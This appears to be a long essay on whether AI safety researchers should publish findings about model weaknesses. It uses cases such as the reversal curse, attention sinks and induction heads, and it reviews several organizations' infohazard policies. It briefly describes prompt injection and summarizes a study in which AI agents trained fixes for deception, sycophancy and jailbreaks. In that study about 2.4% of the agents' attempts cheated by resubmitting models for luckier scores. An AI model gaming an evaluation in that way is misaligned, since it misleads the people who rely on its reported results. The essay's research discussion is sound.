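Alibaba adopted the gate within four months. In its Qwen3-Next post, it cites Xiao and colleagues and says that the gate helps eliminate attention sinks. The published version of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* confirms that Qwen3-Next uses the most effective gate, and *ArchSpace* (2026) describes the later Qwen3.5 as having gated attention too. According to Alibaba Cloud, the NeurIPS selection committee expected the idea to be "widely adopted".

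The paper on sinks helped by giving the Qwen team a name for the phenomenon and a way to understand part of what the gate did. But gates in neural networks go back to the 1990s, and Qiu and colleagues set out to study gates, not to get rid of sinks. Several groups had also found pieces of this independently, as happened with the reversal curse. Researchers reported in 2019 that BERT puts a surprising amount of attention on punctuation and separator tokens, and in 2023 Bondarenko and colleagues found that a gate reduced such concentrations in BERT and in image models.

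Attention sinks may not be a weakness. According to the MIT HAN Lab account, Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks stop a deep model from blending its tokens together too much. They found sinks in 80% of the attention heads of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model.

### Explaining a strength

Researchers can also help developers by explaining something that models do well. For example, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, argues that induction heads play a major part in a model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from its prompt, which is called in-context learning. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose "Daphne Barrington" has appeared once in a prompt and the model now reads "Daphne" again. The induction head finds the token that followed the earlier "Daphne" and makes "Barrington"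 more likely to come next.

Later experiments support this, at least for small models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well models predicted artificial sequences with their induction heads switched off. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, while one with 3 billion became much worse but still beat chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

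People who wanted to replace attention found this explanation useful. Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because it compares each new token with all the earlier ones. A state space model avoids this by carrying forward a running summary of fixed size, but that summary may have lost "Barrington" by the time the second "Daphne" appears.

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a test. In one of its artificial tasks, named after induction heads, a special token appears in a random sequence and again at the end, and the model has to produce whatever followed it the first time. Earlier state space models did badly. The paper introduced a new layer, H3, designed specifically to recall and compare tokens in this way. H3 solved the task, and on ordinary web text its perplexity came within 0.4 points of a transformer's. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) used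 an induction-head task again. Its model, trained on sequences of 256 tokens, still solved the task at a length of a million.

Large models now use later designs from this line of work. Three quarters of the layers in Qwen3-Next use Gated DeltaNet, an alternative to attention that needs less computation. Its inventors presented it as an improvement on Mamba2, Mamba's successor. Alibaba says that it chose Gated DeltaNet because it was better at in-context learning than Mamba2, and kept standard attention in the remaining layers because alternatives of this kind are "weak at recall". The H3 researchers had tested both abilities with their artificial tasks. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that a model with the same mixture of layers beat one with only standard attention on eight of nine benchmarks, but cautions that these results don't isolate which component was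 responsible.

Olsson and colleagues deserve only part of the credit for that line of research. Researchers had used recall tasks to test neural networks since at least 2014, and there were strong financial reasons to look for a replacement for attention that needed less computation. Still, the explanation identified which ability a replacement had to preserve and suggested a quick way to check for it. Processing long texts with less computation is also a more general gain than anything that came from fixing the reversal curse. An author who worries about speeding up AI development should therefore not assume that only papers about weaknesses can do so.

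### Tests designed to be failed

The researchers in these cases came across a weakness, or an ability, and wrote about it. ARC Prize, a foundation, looks for weaknesses deliberately. It publishes puzzles that people can solve and models fail, to get researchers to work on the missing abilities. If publishing weaknesses ever speeds up AI development, it should do so here, because the foundation publishes them for that purpose.

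In ARC-AGI-2, a model sees a few examples of colored grids before and after some change, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive environments that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The foundation's published scores rose quickly on both:

| Test | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | 92.5% |
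| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | 30.16% (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 62.7% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra) |

The last figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows the environment to a model and passes on its moves. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The model was the same both times, so the 37-point difference came from the harness.

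We can't tell from the scores how much of the rise the tests caused. Developers pay attention to the scores, and OpenAI advertised Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched the model. A company might train on similar puzzles, or choose between two designs by checking which does better on them. But models also got better at reasoning, programming and long tasks over the same months, and those improvements would probably have made them better at unfamiliar puzzles too.

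A second, unannounced test of the same abilities, with tasks that look quite different, would help explain any rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3. If scores on the secret test rose as fast as on the public one, the models would have become better at learning new rules. If they rose much more slowly, developers would mostly have been preparing for the public test. Even equal gains wouldn't show whether ARC-AGI-3 had contributed to the general improvement, which could have begun when the public test drew researchers to the problem.

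### Failures that larger models outgrew

The Inverse Scaling Prize shows more clearly what general progress can do. In 2022, its organizers invited people to submit tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones.

Many of the failures didn't last. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the eleven winning tasks, performance fell as models grew and then rose again in the largest ones. The largest models included PaLM, which Google had announced before the prize opened, so nobody can have trained it to fix the winning tasks. The U-shape may arise because some tasks contain an easier task that looks like the real one. Small models can do neither, medium-sized models do the easier one, and the largest can do the real one. Adding a single solved example to the prompt made the downward trend flat or U-shaped on all eleven tasks.

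OpenAI later claimed that GPT-4 did well on Hindsight Neglect, one of the winning tasks, in which a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking when its outcome was misleading. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the organizers' paper, mentions this claim and adds that GPT-4 may not belong to the same series as the earlier models.

If someone had published a special training method for these tasks in the autumn of 2022, and the next generation of models had done well, the method would probably have received the credit. PaLM shows how wrong that could have been. The same caution about assigning credit applies to ARC-AGI-2, which has no comparable check. It applies less to the reversal curse, because larger models in the 2023 experiments did no better on it than smaller ones.

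General progress does not fix every weakness, though. Prompt injection is an attack that hides an instruction in text the model is supposed to process, such as a web page. On the prize's test of this attack, models first improved with size and then got worse. The organizers expected this kind of failure to persist, because a model that is better at following instructions may also be better at following the attacker's.

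### AI agents as repairers

Until recently, people still had to look for a remedy themselves after a test for a weakness was published. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave that search to AI agents. Two of the three work at Anthropic or in its fellowship program. The team chose ten failures that had public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), jailbreaks and prompt injection.

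For each failure, the procedure was as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research on the failure.
2. Five other agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor checked the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
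5. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks. It disqualified methods that clearly harmed mathematics, academic knowledge or instruction-following.
6. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents could optimize for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, which is a reason to be careful with any single public test, including ARC-AGI-3.

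Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents overtook the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. At the reported $4 an hour per agent, a team of five would cost about $130 for that time, excluding the cost of the processors, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

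The comparison overstates the agents' advantage. The researchers had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of their lead is probably luck. On three of the seven failures, the best human idea was easy to beat because it either scored zero or failed the check for harm to other abilities. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours to beat it.

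The team then ran a test closer to a company's real work. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to write training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of Anthropic's safety training. Sonnet 5's best attempt scored 65% on simulated conversations covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

The first proposed fix for the reversal curse came two months after the first paper on it, and FILM-7B came nine months after "Lost in the Middle". If agents can search for a fix overnight, a good benchmark becomes almost as useful to a developer as a remedy. Publishing the remedy then matters less, because a company with the benchmark could soon find one of its own. The slow steps would be noticing the weakness, building a reliable test and checking the fix in a very large model.

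The agents also relied on published research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one known approach. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from the procedure, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29.4%. Each version ran only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that agents like these could make old papers more useful to developers, including papers whose authors thought years ago that nobody would follow them up.

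These results support only limited conclusions. The ten failures concern safety, and the agents only had to avoid damaging other abilities. Nobody has shown that the agents could fix the reversal curse, or any weakness that takes weeks of training to repair. Around 2.4% of their attempts involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same model hoping for a luckier score. The agents also need a failure that a program can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much safety research consists of vaguer tasks, on which people and agents could overlook the same errors and trust a flawed result.

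### The papers nobody followed up

All of these cases are famous, most of them because something came of them. They show that publishing a weakness can lead to a change in a large model, but not how often it does. Suppose researchers publish 500 papers about weaknesses in a year, and developers adopt fixes that draw on five of them. Someone looking for well-documented examples will find those five and may conclude that publication usually leads to adoption, when the true rate is 1%.

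Other cases are missing because companies adopted a fix that outsiders couldn't detect. The fixes for attention sinks are easy to trace because they change a model's architecture, which a developer must reveal when it releases the weights. A fix like the one in FILM-7B changes only the training data. A company could copy it and release the resulting model, and outsiders would see only better scores. The visible cases therefore overstate how often a paper leads to a fix, but they also leave out some of the fixes that companies adopted.

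A fairer study would start with the papers instead of the outcomes. Researchers could list every paper about a weakness from one conference, then check three years later what had happened to each, including those that nobody cited. They would need developers to tell them about changes to training data. They would also need to compare each weakness with similar unpublished ones, since some published weaknesses would have disappeared anyway as models grew.

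## What are the arguments for and against publishing?

Nobody has done a study like that, so people who disagree about publishing argue mostly from general premises about who reads safety research and what they can do with it. Most of the arguments apply to all AI safety research, and some apply better than others to a paper like *The Reversal Curse*.

### The case for silence

Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, argued that almost any insight about AI may be harmful to spread. Her argument goes roughly like this:

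1. It is easier to build an AI far more capable than people than to build one that is also safe.
2. Many more people are trying to build such an AI than to make it safe, and they have far more resources.
3. An insight that both groups could use will therefore mostly help the builders.
4. Safety researchers have to finish before the builders do. A paper that helps the builders more makes things worse, even if it also helps safety.

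She expected authors to object that their idea was already public, and answered that drawing attention to it still does harm because it can become more widely known. The reversal curse fits this argument well, since it attracted little interest until it had a name. She told authors who expect their work to have little effect that even a small effect can be in the wrong direction.

Several people who replied to the post thought she overestimated how much builders learn from safety papers. Ideas that improve capabilities a lot are rare, and researchers see so many proposals that they ignore most of them unless strong experiments or a respected name back them up. The valuable knowledge is which ideas are right. This defense of publishing works better for speculative essays than for *The Reversal Curse*, which came with experiments and code. But those experiments established only that models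 fail, so anyone who wanted a fix still had to find out which one worked.

Another reply was that safety researchers need outside criticism more than capabilities researchers do. A capabilities researcher can change something in training and see whether the model's predictions improve. Someone with a theory about how a model might deceive its overseers often has no such test and depends on other people to find the mistakes. If so, not publishing would harm safety research more than capabilities research. Berglund and colleagues benefited from outside criticism when readers of their forum post persuaded them that Tom Cruise's mother was a bad example.

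Much of the disagreement is about whether current safety research makes AI safer. If almost none of it does, then even a tiny benefit to AI builders outweighs the good of publishing. But that would be a reason to stop doing the research, not just to stop publishing it.

### Ten builders for every safety researcher

According to one reply to Leake, more than ten times as many people seemed to be working on capabilities as on safety. If the two groups are equally talented, progress would speed up by less than 10% if every safety researcher switched to working full time on capabilities, so their safety papers presumably speed it up by even less. But if they stopped publishing, safety research might slow down by half.

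Suppose powerful AI would arrive in ten years if everyone published. If no one published, and this slowed the builders by as much as the argument allows, it would arrive in eleven. Safety researchers working at half speed would do five and a half years' worth of work by then, instead of ten.

The result depends on how much safety papers help the builders. Let s be the help that builders get from one safety researcher's papers, as a multiple of what one capabilities researcher contributes. With ten builders for every safety researcher, silence slows capabilities by s/(10 + s). It leaves safety research better off only if it slows safety work by less than the same fraction:

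| s | Silence pays only if it slows safety work by less than |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 10 | 50% |

If not publishing halved the pace of safety work, it would be worthwhile only if a safety researcher's papers advanced capabilities ten times as much as a capabilities researcher's own work.

The assumption of equal talent may be wrong. The usual counterexample is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Safety researchers did much of the early work on it, and it helped OpenAI turn a text predictor into a popular product. Some critics blame that work for making ChatGPT arrive sooner, which pushed Google to compete harder and drew billions of dollars into AI. Defenders reply that ChatGPT caused excitement because OpenAI released it free to anyone. Anthropic had trained a very similar chatbot earlier and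 used it for research without attracting much notice. In either case, an average value of s can hide a few papers with a very large effect.

The other assumption, that safety work is as relevant to capabilities as work aimed at capabilities (s = 1), was chosen to favor the case against publishing. Most safety papers aren't about capabilities, so s is probably well below 1 for a typical one. By one rough estimate, if a tenth of all researchers worked on safety and never worried about side effects, they would speed up capabilities by less than 1%.

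The 50% figure is the least well supported, because nobody has measured how much safety research would slow down without publication. Private sharing could reduce the slowdown.

The calculation also compares publishing everything with publishing nothing, but authors can withhold some papers and release the rest. Suppose safety researchers withheld one paper in twenty, and those papers accounted for half of the help that builders get. Safety work would slow down by about 2.5%, if withholding a twentieth of the papers caused a twentieth of the assumed 50% slowdown. If s is 1, the builders would slow down by 4.5%, so withholding the papers would be worthwhile. If s is 0.1, the builders would slow down by only 0.5%, and withholding them would not be worthwhile. Even if s is 1, someone would have to identify the right papers in advance.

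Counting people also made more sense in 2024 than in 2026, because AI agents can now do some of the research, as Chen and colleagues showed. Builders have far more computing power than safety researchers and can run far more agents. That could make safety researchers an even smaller share of the total, which would strengthen the case for publishing. But agents also make it easier to turn a published test into a fix, which raises s. It is unclear which effect is larger.

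### Should interpretability research become private?

Some strong supporters of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, think this research should eventually stop being public. They argue that researchers would probably find ways to make models more powerful before they understood them well enough to make them safe. Before that happens, they say, researchers should start sharing their results only within a network of people from different organizations who have promised not to use them to advance capabilities.

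This position is much milder than Leake's. Its supporters accept that sharing less widely slows research. They also doubt that the field is close to results that would help builders much, and they think it still needs open publication to grow.

One argument for publishing interpretability research is that it has done little for capabilities. Even a researcher who wanted safety work to have almost no side effects could not name a leading model that was more accurate because of interpretability. The research on induction heads weakens this argument a little, because it helped people who were looking for alternatives to attention.

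It would be hard to choose when the proposed network should close. Researchers can't take back a result once they publish it, and the first result that matters to people building models may look like a curiosity. The network would probably close too late if it waited for clear evidence, but if it closed early, it would lose the new researchers and outside criticism that its supporters want for the field. Its members would also have to keep their promises when they changed employers.

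### Owain Evans's reasons for publishing

In *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans said he weighs a paper's benefits for safety and understanding against how much it might speed up AI in general. He thought publishing had been a reasonable tradeoff so far.

Leake's simplest argument for publishing was that unpublished research can hardly help safety. He accepted that someone at a large company might share results only with colleagues, but thought that even there the best way to communicate a result was to put it on the internet, where people could easily find it. A private network could weaken this argument, but Leake admitted that no infrastructure for sharing research privately existed. Both sides also face the difficulty that if a weakness makes the most capable models less safe, the people who can repair it are the ones training those models. They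 are also best placed to use the research to make the models more capable.

Evans also argued that control and usefulness are hard to separate. He worried less about capabilities themselves than about people being unable to control them, and he expected most insights that improve control to make models somewhat more useful too. He had made a similar point about a dataset from his group that tests how much a model knows about itself and its circumstances. When the host asked whether companies could train on it to build models that act more independently, Evans replied that companies were already pushing their models in that direction with much larger datasets, and that anyone who knows how to increase this kind of self-knowledge can probably also reduce it.

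Companies could reduce it but might not, since they usually earn more from a more useful model. Evans's group came to the reversal curse because they worried about what models might work out from their training data. A model that can recall facts in both directions has more to reason from, so a general fix for the curse could slightly strengthen the ability that worried the researchers, without giving anyone more control over it.

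His next reason was that capabilities also grow without any understanding. A developer can try many small changes to a model's design and keep whichever works best. Evans gave the example of gating, which Alibaba's Qwen team later explored in much this way. A developer can also just train a larger model for longer. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) supports this point, attributing the differences between OpenAI's early GPT models mainly to scale. GPT-3 used roughly 20,000 times as much computation in training as the original GPT, and nearly all the important innovations were in running such large computations rather than in the design of the models.

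This shows that builders can make progress without understanding their models, but understanding could still help them, perhaps more than usual. If they have spent years on scale and trial and error, they may have overlooked improvements that someone with a good explanation of how the models work could find easily.

Finally, Evans relied on his guess that the effect so far had been small, and he was judging his own field. Even a good record is weak evidence if the danger comes from rare papers. If one safety paper in 200 greatly sped up AI development, there would still be about a 61% chance that a hundred papers in a row included no such paper.

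### A rule against side effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika warned in 2022 that attempts to make AI safer could backfire. Some researchers want to turn that warning into a rule that safety researchers should choose work that measurably improves safety and adds as little as possible to general capabilities.

Supporters of the rule accept that the balance between safety and capabilities is what ultimately matters, but they don't trust researchers to judge it case by case. An author wants to publish and an employer wants a better model, so both have reasons to decide that a particular side effect is worth it. A fixed rule leaves less room for excuses and is easier for a large field to follow.

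The rule can also help divide a vague goal into parts. "Truthful" AI, which sounds like a safety goal, combines at least two things. A model is honest if it reports what it internally represents as true, and accurate if that is in fact true. A model can become more honest without becoming more capable, but making it more accurate does make it more capable, and a very accurate model could help its developer do research on the next one.

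Opponents say the rule can reject projects that are clearly worthwhile. Suppose one project produces 1 unit of safety and no capabilities, and another, with the same effort, produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities. If each unit of capabilities does as much harm as X units of safety do good, the second project is worth 10 − X units of safety, so it is better than the first as long as X is less than 9. But the rule favors the first. Opponents also point out that unreliability stops companies from using AI for many purposes. Almost any research that solved a real reliability problem would therefore make AI more valuable, and safety researchers who avoided all such work would give up a lot to cause only a small delay.

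Supporters answer that commercial value is different from general capabilities. Research on adversarial robustness, for example, makes models harder to fool with inputs designed to mislead them. This makes image classifiers safer to use but has tended to make them less accurate on ordinary images.

A researcher could try to settle such cases by measuring both sides, but measuring them is difficult. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks, 2024) describes AI safety as poorly defined and inconsistently measured, and the relationship between safety benchmarks and general capabilities as unclear.

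The rule is even harder to apply to a paper that only describes a weakness. *The Reversal Curse* improved no model, so there was no side effect to measure before publication. Its effect on AI progress depends on whether somebody else will use it to build a better model, and no benchmark can measure that in advance. So although the rule works reasonably well for choosing between training methods, researchers who describe a failure still have to rely on the kind of judgment that it was meant to replace.

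### What people learn from a weakness

Publishing a weakness, unlike publishing a new training method, can correct people who trust a model too much. Suppose a journalist asks a chatbot, without web search, who directed an obscure film, and the model can't answer. The journalist might conclude that the model has learned nothing about the director, unless they have heard of the reversal curse and know to try the question the other way round.

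Published weaknesses also help people predict when AI will be able to do a certain job. A benchmark score only shows how well a model does on the questions somebody thought to include. A failure that larger models share suggests that scale alone may not be enough to fix it.

A published weakness can mislead people once it is out of date. GPT-4's 2023 scores on questions about celebrities' parents, for example, are a poor guide to current models. If legislators or safety teams take an old failure as proof that AI is still harmless, publishing it has made them less careful. Researchers can reduce this risk by naming the models they tested and releasing a repeatable test, but that test also helps developers look for a fix.

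#### Publishing strengths as well

Some safety researchers argue for publishing information about models' strengths as well as their weaknesses. They point out that a developer who underestimates a model may guard it poorly or wrongly assume it can't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond more readily to dangerous abilities when they have seen evidence of them. Engineers who work with models every day already have a good sense of what the models can do, so publication mostly informs people outside AI companies.

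This information could still speed up development by attracting investment or suggesting improvements. One answer is that faster progress now can mean slower progress later, because it uses up easy improvements that developers would otherwise make when AI is more dangerous. Suppose an early improvement brings powerful AI forward by a day, but slower progress later delays it by half a day. If a day of preparation near the end is worth twice as much as a day now, the two effects cancel out. One supporter of openness put the overall benefits of sharing such information at five to ten times the harm from acceleration, but called this a wild guess.

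Leake tentatively disagreed in a comment. She thought that some people who learn how powerful AI is will decide to build it, and that they will do more harm than those who are frightened by it can prevent, because a single successful builder could cause a catastrophe.

Her objection is weaker when the builders are already convinced that AI is powerful, because then publishing mostly informs everyone else. It also applies less to weaknesses, because a paper that shows a model failing at something simple is unlikely to persuade anybody that AI is powerful, and might even put off an investor. The danger from such a paper is that somebody who already wants to build powerful AI will learn what to fix.

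Publishing strengths can also start a competition if companies want the highest score on a test of dangerous abilities. Testers can discourage this by publishing how many models completed each task without naming them. Legislators still learn what models can do, and companies have less to advertise. The same method would work for some weaknesses, since readers can learn that most leading models share a failure without seeing a ranking.

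### Why software flaws are a poor comparison

People who find a flaw in software often tell the company that makes it, wait for a fix and then publish the flaw. AI researchers have borrowed the practice and the arguments for it. In 2019, OpenAI initially withheld the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and news. It called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two critics, master's students at Brown University, published their own version of the model to show that secrecy was futile. One of them also drew a comparison with computer security, pointing out that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing.

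Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* why disclosing software flaws often works. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and it removes the flaw completely. An automatic update can then deliver it to everyone. Attackers would quite likely have found the flaw anyway, so publication helps them less than it helps the defenders.

Locks are harder to fix than software. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out the master key to a building from one ordinary key. No cheap and fully effective remedy existed, and owners would have had to replace or modify locks all over the world by hand. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe think that misuse of AI is often more like this case than like a software flaw. For example, criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited people's habit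 of recognizing each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant share of cases.

Their analysis is mainly about deliberate misuse, and the comparison with software fails in another way for someone who worries about acceleration. People disclose software flaws so that developers will fix them. If a developer fixes a model that cannot reverse facts, the model becomes more capable, which is what critics of publication want to avoid. Telling the company first would make this worse, because it would give a leading developer a private head start while users and outside researchers learned nothing.

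The appendix on unintended harm is closer to the present question. In it, Shevlane and Dafoe consider technology that is dangerous because it is defective, such as a text generator that produces racist remarks. They note that the main remedy is to repair the technology, and that researchers could delay publication until somebody has done so. Such a delay makes sense for a defect that hurts people, but it would do nothing to stop a more capable model from arriving.

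Many weaknesses both harm people now and limit what a model can do. For example, a model that resists prompt injection protects its users and is also easier to sell as an assistant that reads their email. The comparison with software is useful insofar as a weakness harms people now, but it is misleading when the weakness only limits what the model can do, as the reversal curse mostly does.

#### Who gains the most from a paper?

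Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a result but could not have discovered it themselves. Researchers at Anthropic and Meta had found the reversal curse independently, so their companies probably learned less from the paper describing it than smaller developers did. Helping smaller developers catch up does not directly make the most capable models arrive sooner, although it could pressure the leading companies to move faster.

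The effect of publishing also depends on what an author releases. A skilled team can often rebuild the code from a good description, so releasing code mainly helps less skilled readers. An original idea can help even the leading developers if they had not thought of it. *The Reversal Curse* was less useful to them because it proposed no fix.

#### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Authors often defend publishing a finding by saying that others would soon have found the same thing, and sometimes they are right. Within two months of GPT-3's release, for example, several people independently discovered that it did better if it worked through a problem step by step. But the same argument can also be a reason not to publish. If builders are certain to discover something, a safety researcher can wait until they publish it and then discuss it freely, and the only harm to safety research is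 the delay.

Shevlane and Dafoe say authors should ignore what difference their own paper will make and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise each group might publish because it expects the others to, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did.

This is good advice if the groups would otherwise follow each other's example, but less convincing if some of them will publish regardless. For example, an agreement among safety researchers to keep quiet about the reversal curse would not have stopped Allen-Zhu and Li from publishing a few days later.

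## How do researchers decide whether to publish?

Researchers with a finished paper have to decide whether to publish it before anyone has settled those arguments. Berglund and colleagues faced this decision in 2023, and some of their process is public.

### The review of the reversal curse paper

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. In their paper's list of author contributions, Berglund and colleagues credit Mikita Balesni and Owain Evans with work on an information hazard review. Balesni had helped discover the reversal curse and Evans managed the project, so two people with a stake in the paper were judging whether to release it.

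Evans said in *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that the team also asked someone at a leading AI company how much releasing the paper would speed up capabilities. He explained that a person outside the group is less likely to share its biases.

The text of the review, the adviser's name and the adviser's answer are not public. Since the team published the paper, the adviser presumably didn't predict a large effect, or the team thought the benefits outweighed it. The acknowledgments list 17 people who commented on the paper, including Roger Grosse, whose paper had reported the effect of word order, but nothing links any of them to the review.

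Other authors therefore can't use the team's reasoning, and nobody can compare the adviser's prediction with what happened. A short summary would have revealed little once the paper was out. Keeping the name private is easier to justify, because an employee may speak more frankly anonymously.

### Asking someone at an AI company

An employee of a leading developer who advises researchers on whether to publish may know whether the company has already noticed a weakness, whether anyone there wants to fix it, and what other work needs the same engineers. Outsiders can only guess at this. But the employee may not know what other teams are doing, and can't speak for rival companies.

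An employee may also be unable to answer fully. Saying "We found that last year" would reveal something about the company's research, so a careful employee might say only that the paper seems fine. The authors then can't tell whether the employee thinks the weakness is unimportant or already has a fix for it.

The adviser's interests could bias the answer either way. An adviser has a reason to call publication harmless if their company would gain from reading about the weakness, and a reason to recommend silence if their rivals don't know about it. Asking people at two companies would help reveal such a bias, but it would also disclose the finding to a second company.

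The main difficulty with consulting an employee is that asking the question discloses the finding. *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* proposes that people who hear a secret should respect the judgment of whoever considers it dangerous, even if they disagree. The proposal has two acknowledged gaps: the listener might use the secret in their own research, or they might drift towards the same topic without noticing why, rediscover the result, and believe that they found it independently.

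If authors consult an employee of a leading developer about a finding and publish a few weeks later, the company gains only a short head start. The harm is greatest if they keep the finding secret, because the employee is then one of the few people who know about it. For the reversal curse the risk was small, since researchers at Anthropic had already published evidence of it. A group with a less familiar finding could ask a former employee first, or describe the weakness only in general terms.

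### Written procedures

Some researchers have written down how to make these decisions. Their procedures differ most in what authors should do when they are unsure.

The lightest procedure, proposed by some interpretability researchers, is to decide case by case. Authors compare how much a result would help safety with how much it would help someone build a more capable model. If it is unlikely to help much with capabilities, they publish it widely. Otherwise, they first show it to a few trusted people and organizations. One useful test is whether the result would directly help someone improve a model without improving anyone's understanding of models. The procedure takes little time, but it depends on authors judging their own work correctly.

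The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and other organizations, offers six recommendations on publishing, aimed at individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. It expects full openness to be right in most cases. It has also drafted questions for authors, such as how likely another group is to make the same discovery, and how soon. It suggests that authors imagine regretting publication a year later and work out why, then do the same for a decision not to publish.

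Most of these questions concern malicious use, accidents and harm to vulnerable people. An author who worries about faster AI progress would have to adapt them, for instance by asking who could build a better model with the result instead of who could misuse it. The questions are also not scored, so two authors could give the same answers and decide differently.

The Partnership on AI warns about the side effects of review as well. Researchers may avoid a slow process, so the Partnership suggests clearing low-risk work quickly. A company could also claim to be acting responsibly when it is really protecting its intellectual property. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference, because the research goes unpublished either way.

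#### Secret unless everyone agrees

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) is much stricter. Conjecture, an AI safety company, wanted to keep its research from speeding up the arrival of very capable AI. Its staff label every project when it starts:

- secret, for named individuals only
- private, for named groups, such as the staff of two organizations
- public, for anyone

A coordinator, in this case the head of the company, knows about every secret and private project. Anyone can ask to start a project as a secret, and the coordinator normally agrees. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities should start as a secret. Making a private project public requires the agreement of all its members and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company. Anyone who deliberately leaks a secret loses their job.

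The policy gives five examples of dangerous information, all about training networks faster. Even telling outsiders that the company is interested in a published technique counts, because it could draw attention to the technique. None of the examples is a symptom like the reversal curse. Still, almost any discovery about how models learn could conceivably lead to better models, so the company would probably have kept the curse secret at first. Whether it later published the finding would have depended on the people involved, because the policy describes who decides in much more detail than how they should weigh a finding.

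Conjecture limits access to its secrets even among its own staff, because a secret that the whole company knows is unlikely to last. It calculates that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is only 21%. At 99% each, the chance is 74%. The calculation assumes that leaks are independent.

#### Internal unless there is a reason to publish

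The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that studies how to make very capable AI safe. In *2018 Update Our New Research Directions* (2018), it said that most of its new results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit for safety.

MIRI gave two analogies to explain why its researchers couldn't release only the harmless results. Interval arithmetic uses an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number. It keeps errors under control but doesn't make ordinary calculations faster, so an insight like that would be safe to share. Probability theory alone doesn't enable a computer to recognize a cat in a photograph, but it was central to developing machine learning systems that can. MIRI thought its insights might resemble either one, and that it might take years to find out which.

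The institute also expected its researchers to think more freely. They had been avoiding some ideas because they hadn't worked out whether those ideas were safe to share. They reported that their discussions ranged more widely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that what they said would stay private. Under the new policy, they could tell a colleague about an idea at once and consider the danger only if somebody wanted to release it. Researchers don't have this freedom if they decide about each paper after it is finished.

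MIRI expected that withholding research would make it harder to recruit researchers, get useful criticism from outside and show donors what they were paying for. Outside researchers would also have less time to build on anything MIRI released late, and might waste effort rediscovering it.

MIRI's reasons for keeping research private don't apply well to a paper like *The Reversal Curse*. The institute argued that outsiders would get little from its early, half-confused ideas about theory, so keeping them private did little harm. A clear experimental result is useful to outsiders immediately, and they can check it.

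| Procedure | What to do when unsure | Who decides | Probable result for the reversal curse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability proposal | Show it to trusted people first | The authors | Publication |
| Partnership on AI | Consider a limited release | The authors or their employer | Publication |
| Conjecture | Keep it secret | Everyone on the project and most of the outside advisers | Secret at first |
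| MIRI | Keep it internal | The institute | Internal, unless someone made a case for release |

#### Which procedures still apply?

The interpretability proposal and the Partnership on AI's recommendations were only advice. By December 2024, Conjecture had edited the rules in its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) to list the people who would take over from the coordinator by job title instead of name. The policy was still on the company's website in August 2026, though that doesn't prove that staff still follow it.

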